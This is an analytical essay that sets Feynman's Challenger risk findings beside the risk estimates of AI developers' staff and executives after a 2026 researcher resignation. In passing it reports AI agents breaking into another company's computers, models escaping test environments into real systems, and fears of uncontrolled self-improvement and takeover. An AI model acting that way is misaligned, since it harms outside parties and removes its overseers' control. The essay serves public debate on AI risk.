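# Feynman's engineer–manager risk gap and the risk estimates inside AI developers

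## What Feynman found at NASA and whether the record bore him out

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to find the cause. The commission traced the accident to a rubber seal in a joint of one of the two solid rocket boosters, which help lift the Shuttle for the first two minutes of flight. The seal, stiff from the cold, let hot gas escape, and the gas burned a hole in the main fuel tank. The physicist Richard Feynman, a commissioner, also asked how likely such a loss had been all along. The commission printed his answer, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, as Appendix F to its report.

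Feynman found that people at NASA disagreed about the Shuttle's risk by a factor of up to a thousand. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. People now compare the companies that build advanced AI with NASA on this gap between the risk estimates of technical staff and those of their managers, so it matters what each figure was based on and which was closer to the truth.

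### Where the engineers' figure came from

In a lecture at Caltech, Feynman (1987) described how Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers on the ground could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Ullian needed a failure rate for the boosters, so he checked the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25.

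That count includes the first few flights of each new design, when the makers are still finding their errors, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. Special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring it a little below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the day. Each Shuttle flew with two boosters, which doubles the failure rate per flight, so even with special care the risk from the boosters alone would be nearly 1 in 50. The engineers' 1 in 100 is therefore a rough figure. Feynman himself concluded that the risk was "of the order of a percent" and added that it was difficult to be more accurate.

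The main engines had no such history, so he had to work from their running time. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, on test stands and in flight, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, and the engineers had probably fixed many of the causes. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds means a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. A flight uses three engines, which raises the risk, but some failures would stay inside one engine and the Shuttle could abort on the other two. He therefore declined to put the risk to a mission from unknown faults below 1 in 500, and known faults that nobody had yet fixed added to that risk.

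If anything, this estimate understated the engine's risk. Three failures in the latest 125,000 seconds is one for every 83 firings of mission length, so the figure of 1 in 500 holds only if most of the recent repairs had worked.

Feynman also collected four other estimates of the engine risk:

- 1 in 10,000, from engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engine
- 1 in 300, from engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama
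- 1 in 100,000, from the NASA management to whom the Marshall engineers reported
- 1 or 2 in 100, from an independent engineer who consulted for NASA

Rocketdyne's engineers were about 33 times more optimistic than Marshall's and only ten times less optimistic than NASA's managers, so the estimates do not divide neatly by rank. An engineer's employer seems to have mattered too.

The Caltech lecture contains the best-known version of the disagreement. Feynman had asked Marshall for a talk with a couple of engineers and no managers, but managers came anyway. He asked whether engineers and managers differed over the engines as they had over the boosters. A middle manager named Lovingood said of course not, since he had trained as an engineer himself. Feynman then asked each person to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of its engines. All three engineers wrote something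 close to 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said his confidence was 100 percent, then added "minus epsilon", which he put at 1 in 100,000.

The 1 in 200 does not match the 1 in 300 that Feynman gave for Marshall's engineers in Appendix F, and three engineers and one manager are a tiny sample. They also all answered after the accident. But the engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so hindsight can explain little of the difference between the engineers' and the manager's estimates.

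### How managers kept to 1 in 100,000

The managers' number was not based on any comparable count. NASA had needed a risk estimate because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the first study put the historical failure rate of solid-fuel boosters at about 1 in 40, and that NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force criticised the study for setting its data aside and assigning risk levels arbitrarily. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000. NASA thus used the same number for the boosters alone, the engines alone and the whole vehicle, which cannot have been right for all three because the risk to the whole must exceed the risk from any one part.

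Feynman quoted NASA's justification from a Johnson document of February 1985, which said that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether that meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The document also said that crewed programmes, with their history of success, relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probability. Feynman thought this was inconsistent, because NASA was appealing to history while refusing to estimate a failure rate from it, which Ullian had done. And if NASA was going to rely on judgment instead, it had to explain why its engineers and managers judged the risk so differently.

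Much of NASA's reassurance came from flights that had returned safely. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and hot gas repeatedly eroded them or blew past them. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing anomalies in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, including all of the last ten. After one serious case in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) quotes the commission's finding that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived the constraint six times in a row. NASA treated each safe return as an argument for the next launch, which Feynman compared to Russian roulette, where surviving the first pull of the trigger is little comfort for the second.

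On an earlier flight, 51-C, gas had eroded an O-ring seal to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials said the seals had "a safety factor of three". Feynman called this a strange use of the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three can bear three times the load its designers expect, which leaves room for surprises. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor. The O-rings were not designed to erode. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from joint to joint, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the data points behind it were twice the value on the fitted curve and others were half.

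The rules for certifying engines loosened in a similar way. NASA initially followed the practice of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft. To certify an engine for a given running time, the FAA required two samples to run for twice that time without a failure. NASA later applied this rule to components instead of whole engines. Cracks then appeared in the turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump, the earliest found after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The FAA counts a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA set the limit at that same 1,375 seconds. NASA argued that this was conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them, and newer tests showed cracks as early as 1,150 seconds.

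In the last step, only a blade broken right through counted as a failure, since inspectors could find and replace cracked ones between flights. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the argument might be correct, but he asked how anyone knew that cracks always grew slowly enough. He blamed the launch schedule for all these changes in the criteria. Engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original criteria, so people changed them in small steps, with plausible reasons, and the flights went up on time.

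### Two explanations and an exception

Feynman suggested two possible reasons why management claimed so low a risk. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its perfection in order to keep its funds. Or the managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" between them and their engineers. If the managers privately agreed with the engineers, they were describing one risk inside the organisation and another outside it. Managers and engineers disagreed about the danger only if the managers believed their own figure.

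There is some evidence for both explanations. Jones describes a programme whose existence was often in danger and which inflated its promises of cheap and frequent flights to win support. He also finds an older habit of suppressing damaging estimates. When an analysis during the Apollo programme gave a chance of success of less than 5 percent, NASA's administrator feared that the numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the work. On the other side, senior people relied on the 1 in 100,000 figure in purely internal arguments. According to Feynman, when Ullian argued for his explosive charges, they answered that the Shuttle was too safe to need any. Feynman later combined the two explanations. His theory was that people at the top were partly aware that they had exaggerated to Congress, and preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties because that made it easier to sound honest.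 He admitted that many people had told him the theory was wrong.

Feynman found one group whose standards had not slipped. The programmers responsible for the Shuttle's flight software tested each new line of code, then each module, then the complete system. An independent team then tried to make the finished software fail, testing it as a customer would. An error found at this stage had not yet endangered anyone, but the staff treated it as very serious and studied how it had arisen. Feynman reported that this had happened only about six times. Some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests as an unnecessary expense, and he urged NASA to resist.

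Orr (2015), who had helped test the shuttle's flight software, reviewed its faults in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. Despite careful testing, more than 300 errors were still undiscovered when Challenger was lost, and one that could have killed a crew in a rare kind of aborted launch had flown on nearly every mission since the first. But people responded differently to warnings about the software. In 1984 the software team suspected a timing fault in the commands that release the boosters and the fuel tank. NASA ordered a hardware test, the test confirmed the danger, and managers halted a launch that was only hours away.

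### What the flights showed

Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the programme. Suppose that every flight carried the same chance of loss, *p*, and that one flight had no effect on another. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a loss is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the two estimates give these results:

| Outcome | If the risk is 1 in 100 | If the risk is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No loss in 24 flights | 0.79 | 0.9998 |
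| No loss in 24 flights, then a loss on the 25th | 0.0079 | 0.00001 |
| Two or more losses in 135 flights | 0.39 | 0.0000009 |

The first row quantifies the Russian roulette argument. Twenty-four safe flights were likely on either estimate, so they should have shifted anyone's odds towards the managers by a factor of only about 1.3. A first loss on the 25th flight was nearly 800 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. Someone who had thought the managers' figure a hundred times more likely to be right than the engineers' should, after Challenger, have favoured the engineers' figure by about eight to one.

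The Shuttle flew until 2011, and Jones gives its final record as 133 successful missions and two losses. The second loss was Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 68. That result would be unremarkable if the engineers' estimate were right, but would have had a chance of about one in a million if the managers' estimate were right.

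Both estimates were too low for the early flights, if NASA's later analysis is right. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flying to estimate the risk at each stage. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relayed the results from the newspaper Florida Today: 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, up to and including Challenger's last, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper written partly at NASA headquarters, give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. By either figure, the engineers had understated the early risk about tenfold and the managers about ten-thousandfold.

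If the risk of loss was 1 in 9 per flight and then 1 in 10, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, so it had been lucky. The flight record alone cannot prove that, because a first loss on the 25th flight is about equally probable at those rates and at a steady 1 in 100. The higher figures depend on what engineers learned from the two accidents about the seals and about the foam that came off the fuel tank and struck Columbia's wing. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents had exposed them.

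John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time". He has a point about the 1 in 10 figure. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis could have found at the time, which would put the best available answer near 1 in 50. Ullian's count of old rockets had already suggested a risk of roughly that size, and it gave no support for 1 in 100,000.

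### Vaughan's objection

The engineers' estimate was much better, but that does not mean they were trying to stop the flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and came to doubt the usual story of managers who knew better and broke the rules. As Jones summarises her work, she expected misconduct and found people following procedure. A waiver, for example, recorded a decision made after a formal risk assessment, and the managers who signed one did not think they were evading anything. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan called the launch a disastrous mistake. She called the process behind it "normalization of deviance", in which people saw repeated signs that something was wrong and, because nothing terrible had happened yet, gradually came to treat those signs as normal. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history,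 applies the same idea to the foam strikes that preceded the loss of Columbia.

Vaughan told the story through the engineers as well as the managers, and Feynman's evidence fits her account better than one might expect. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known almost from the beginning that the joint did not work as designed. Feynman said they kept improvising repairs while the Shuttle kept flying. A clear split between engineers and managers came late, over temperature. Shortly before the launch, with the temperature at 29°F, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Marshall objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

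This most weakens Feynman's first explanation. If managers believed in their own procedures, they were not simply selling the government a figure they knew to be false, though Jones reports that Vaughan held NASA's top administrators responsible and thought that blaming middle managers had drawn attention away from them. Feynman's second explanation holds in modified form. Vaughan also found that knowledge of the danger was not passed on, but she attributed this to the organisation's structure, whereas Feynman suspected that people did not want to hear it. The two accounts nearly agree on how standards slowly relaxed.

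Feynman learned that the people who worked on the main engines kept their fingers crossed at every launch. They thought the engines alone might bring down one flight in 200, but they kept preparing them for the next flight. The division between engineers who saw the danger and managers who were blind to it is therefore too simple.

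## The case that AI developers have the same gap

People who liken AI developers to NASA tend to conflate three claims. The first is that researchers think the technology is more dangerous than their executives do, as NASA's engineers thought the Shuttle was more dangerous than their managers did. The second is that people of all ranks inside a company speak more frankly about the danger to each other than to the public. Feynman suggested a similar gap at NASA, that it had exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to keep its funds. The third is that staff and leaders alike acknowledge a serious risk and go ahead anyway. NASA's engine staff showed a similar gap between belief and decision when they crossed their fingers at every launch and then got the next one ready.

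Evidence for one of these gaps can count against another. If executives privately have the same fears as their researchers but play them down in interviews, they lack candour even though they agree with their researchers about the risk.

### Who has made the comparison

Writers have rarely applied the Challenger case to AI developers explicitly. The philosopher Huw Price used both the O-ring decision and Feynman's figures in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay about AI, but he was criticizing the journal *Nature*, whose editors had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argued that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously.

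Price retold the story of Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo six months before the launch. When the engineers advised against launching, a NASA official said he was "appalled", and Thiokol's managers put on what the engineers called their "management hats". In Price's comparison, the journal's editors resemble those managers because they dismissed a warning from people who knew the subject better. He did not compare AI executives to the managers, and he counted leading scientists from industry among those giving the warning.

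He also explained where the analogy fails. Boisjoly's team had designed the part whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody was about to launch the kind of AI that the scientists feared. NASA had committees to weigh the engineers' advice, and AI had no equivalent. The stakes also differed, since the shuttle carried seven people and the fears about AI concerned all eight billion.

Price cited Feynman's figures of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 to ask how much risk would be tolerable. He described 1 in 100,000 as the risk NASA's managers aimed for, although Feynman's complaint was that they claimed to have achieved it. Price suggested a crude ceiling of about 1 in 10 million for AI, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

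Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) also used an aviation comparison, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. An important difference from Challenger is that the AI researcher Axios had in mind had just published his estimate, while the public learned of the Shuttle engineers' estimate only after the accident.

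### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first of his seven posts by 13 September.

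Coxon's third post is the most relevant to the comparison with NASA. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes it in full. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately".

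Coxon alleged that executives and senior researchers share a fear and soften it when they talk to outsiders. He did not say that the researchers were more afraid than the executives.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also described the two companies differently. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic staff, he wrote, understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. His charge against Anthropic is therefore a gap between belief and decision. He did not describe worried engineers working under complacent managers at either company.

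Evan Hubinger replied within an hour and a half. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

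Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, then wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more of the posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability he would put on literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the current pace.

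### How the leaders replied

In its first official response, Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", a statement paddo dismissed as boilerplate. The contrast with Hubinger's admission that there was no plan looks a little like the exchange at Marshall, where engineers wrote down a number and their manager professed confidence. But the two statements are compatible, because a company can have stronger safeguards than its rivals and still have no plan for superintelligence.

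Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then agreed with much of what Coxon had said. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which raised two of Coxon's worries: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also argued that an extra year or two to work on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

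OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo, but VandeHei and Allen noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other senior figures had warned days earlier that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called the race towards self-improving AI risky and said he favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board on 9 September. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it".

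### Whether insiders are less frank in public

Amodei supplied some of the best evidence for a gap between private and public statements. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Coxon's post described private conversations that outsiders cannot check, and it named nobody. A chief executive has less reason to invent a similar accusation against his own industry, though the remark also flatters Anthropic, which presents itself as the frank company.

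In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). If such agreements kept staff silent, the public record before September 2026 would understate how worried they were.

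Sceptics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract money, whereas NASA, in Feynman's first explanation, understated risk to keep its funding. In their view, exaggeration makes the companies' products seem all-powerful, which would raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits the largest firms. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger posted, so the suspicion was natural.

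It fits Coxon poorly, however. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He did still hold equity in OpenAI. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Such a statement is weaker evidence than forfeited shares, but VandeHei and Allen had heard much the same during months of private conversations with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, whom they found "increasingly spooked".

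Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the replies to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people who had long held a view in private felt able to voice it once others did. Lichtenberg raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which people copy a view because others seem to hold it, and the result can look like more agreement than exists. It is impossible to tell from the replies alone which occurred. But the people in those earlier conversations sounded frightened months before the posts, so they cannot have caught the fear from the posts, and Mowshowitz's reading explains at least part of what happened.

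The evidence supports a difference of tone. Chief executives had been giving alarming estimates in public for years, so Coxon cannot mean that they all hid the danger. His complaint makes more sense if he means that they sounded calmer than they felt.

### Whether researchers and executives disagree

People who argue for a gap by rank can point first to resignations. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". On this view, the people closest to the problem keep concluding that those who set the schedule are not listening, as Thiokol's engineers might have concluded the night before the launch.

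These resignations show a dispute over conduct. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities, but someone could share his exact estimate of the danger and still rank those priorities differently. Similarly, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners".

The people who resign or post are also a self-selected group. Zeteo's list had nine names, and a researcher who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 has little reason to announce it during an uproar. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that a substantial group of staff at the leading developers shared Coxon's views, but was not sure they were a majority. He also thought that people at these companies, especially Anthropic, worked with "a religious energy" that distorted their forecasts. He considered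 complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but took seriously the chance of lesser disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

If Lambert is right, the NASA comparison fails for a different reason. Ullian based his estimate for the boosters on nearly 2,900 rocket flights, whereas Hubinger offered a personal judgment about something that has never happened. Hubinger's closeness to the work may have biased that judgment as well as informed it.

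On 28 July 2026 a much larger group, made up of employees of the leading AI companies, had published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed, and that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They were concerned about the combination of fierce competition and research that AI was speeding up.

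The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other companies.

Unlike Thiokol's managers, AI executives joined their many employees in signing the letter asking for a means of slowing down. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, Pachocki, and Sutskever, who now has his own company. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for slower development with White House officials.

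The letter is also little evidence of anyone's probabilities. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a request for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could sign that as a precaution. Showing a gap by rank would require asking a developer's researchers and executives the same question and comparing their answers, as Feynman did at Marshall. Marks wrote in his post that he thought concern rose with seniority, which is a hint of how the comparison might come out.

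### Going ahead anyway

The critics' case is strongest on the gap between belief and decision, because both sides accept its premise. Marks wrote that companies keep building what they fear because of commercial pressure and worry about "less responsible" competitors. Coxon had said that safety might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei replied in an essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and left Anthropic to choose its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Paddo judged this more harshly than Marks had, and thought Amodei had accepted the description of the problem but proposed the opposite solution.

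OpenAI is open to the same criticism. On the day Coxon resigned, the company told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. But both companies had paused some testing that summer after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems, so they were not simply ignoring the danger.

Anthropic's defence, the argument Coxon attributed to it, is not obviously inconsistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if the company stays in the race and 12 percent if it drops out and leaves the field to less careful rivals. They could then believe the risk is terrible and still think it right to continue. NASA had no such excuse for launching Challenger in the cold, because it could have waited for a warmer day and no competitor would have flown the Shuttle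 in its place.

Coxon would answer that every developer can make this argument, and that together they create the race each of them cites as its reason. If all of them slowed down, the risk might fall to 5 percent, which is better than either option open to Anthropic alone. Amodei's claim about an extra year or two implies that he agrees. The dispute is therefore about whether a joint slowdown is achievable, and what a company should do until it is. Coxon told Axios that his colleagues' view of OpenAI and China sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia", which helped people justify continuing.

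In October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI proposed taking part of the release decision away from AI companies. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reported the call for releases of the most advanced models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". One could support this without believing that executives underestimate the risk. NASA both set the launch schedule and judged whether the engines were fit to fly, and it relaxed its criteria when they conflicted with the schedule. A nuclear operator would need an outside regulator's agreement to do that.

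## The case that the gap is absent or runs the other way

The main reason to doubt that AI developers have NASA's gap between managers and engineers is that several AI company leaders have publicly said the danger is high. At NASA, the official figure was the low one, and the public learned of the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 only after seven people had died.

### What the leaders have said

Dario Amodei gave the best-known figure in 2025, when he told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase could cover disasters well short of extinction, and the estimate has no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists his estimate as 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has put the risk as high as 20 percent, according to Axios. The review lists his estimate as 10 to 30 percent.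 Neither source gives the date of Musk's estimate or the exact event he had in mind.

Sam Altman's statements have varied more, and none of the following included a numerical estimate. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In an interview in November 2023, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct and expected things to be great. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt, Axios reported.

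Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also expressed concern without giving a figure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) records that he and Amodei both favoured slower development at the 2026 World Economic Forum, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

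Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the exception. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he made a narrower denial, saying that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year was "really in the ballpark" of existential risk.

Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg have not quantified the risk from AI, just as Lovingood, the Marshall manager, at first would not quantify the risk he was asked about. Lovingood eventually settled on 1 in 100,000. Zuckerberg might choose a figure that low, but it is hard to imagine Altman or Hassabis doing so after signing a statement that ranks AI with nuclear war.

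In September 2026 several chief executives called for a slowdown. Amodei's essay came first, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. It contained a three-part plan, and Anthropic committed to the first part whatever its rivals did. Under that part, outside evaluators would get permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems to check its safety measures and report on incidents. Altman quickly agreed with the call to slow down (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post), and Musk replied that Amodei was "right" (TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that a loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

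Someone who calls for everyone to slow down risks little if they expect the call to fail, and these calls were unlikely to succeed. President Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar that he had leaned towards thinking the calls "purely performative", but now thought it hardly mattered whether they were, because neither government would slow down. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies were exaggerating how much of the problem was coordination, and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

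Irving is criticizing conduct, so the criticism concerns the gap between belief and decision. The calls are still evidence against a gap between managers and engineers. NASA's managers insisted that the Shuttle was safe enough to keep to its schedule, whereas these executives were telling the public that their industry was moving too fast to be safe.

### Whether concern rises with seniority

The most direct testimony against a NASA-style gap comes from Samuel Marks, the team leader at Anthropic, who said in his reply to Coxon that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted by Nolan). If he is right, the gap between ranks at AI developers runs in the opposite direction from NASA's.

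This is one insider's impression, and Marks gave no figures. He wrote about AI developers in general, but he presumably knows his own company best. "Senior" could also mean a veteran researcher with no say over what the company releases, in which case the remark would not be about leadership.

The pattern could arise in at least three ways. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more, for example about unreleased models. Feynman and Vaughan found the reverse at NASA, where knowledge of the danger failed to reach the top. Seniority may instead reflect when people joined. Those who came early, when the company was small and few outsiders took the danger seriously, may have come because they were worried, and many of them would be senior by now. Finally, junior staff may be just as worried but quieter, because they have more to lose than a team leader from being known as worriers.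 According to The Jerusalem Post, current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind said in recorded testimonies that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

OpenAI fits Marks's remark less well. When Altman said that the industry "may have to" pace itself, some of his researchers used stronger language. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people had to coordinate "to survive" (Axios). The difference is one of tone, but it resembles the gap at NASA, where engineers saw more risk than managers did.

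Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, is more pessimistic than most researchers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46 percent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His views are not evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed before he arrived.

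At Anthropic, Amodei put the chance that things go really badly at 25 percent, and Evan Hubinger, who works under him, put the chance that all humans die within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger's outcome is only one of the ways things could go really badly, so Amodei's number would be higher even if the two men agreed about everything. The figures therefore don't show a gap in either direction.

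### What researchers estimate

No one appears to have published a survey in which the staff and executives of a single AI developer answered the same question about catastrophe. The nearest substitute is to compare AI developers' leaders with AI researchers in general.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the best-known survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Different respondents got slightly different questions, and one version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 1,321 people answered that version, with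 a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

Amodei's estimate of 25 percent is five times the researchers' median and about one and a half times their mean. Musk's estimate of 20 percent is four times the median and slightly above the mean. On these figures, both men are more worried than the typical researcher.

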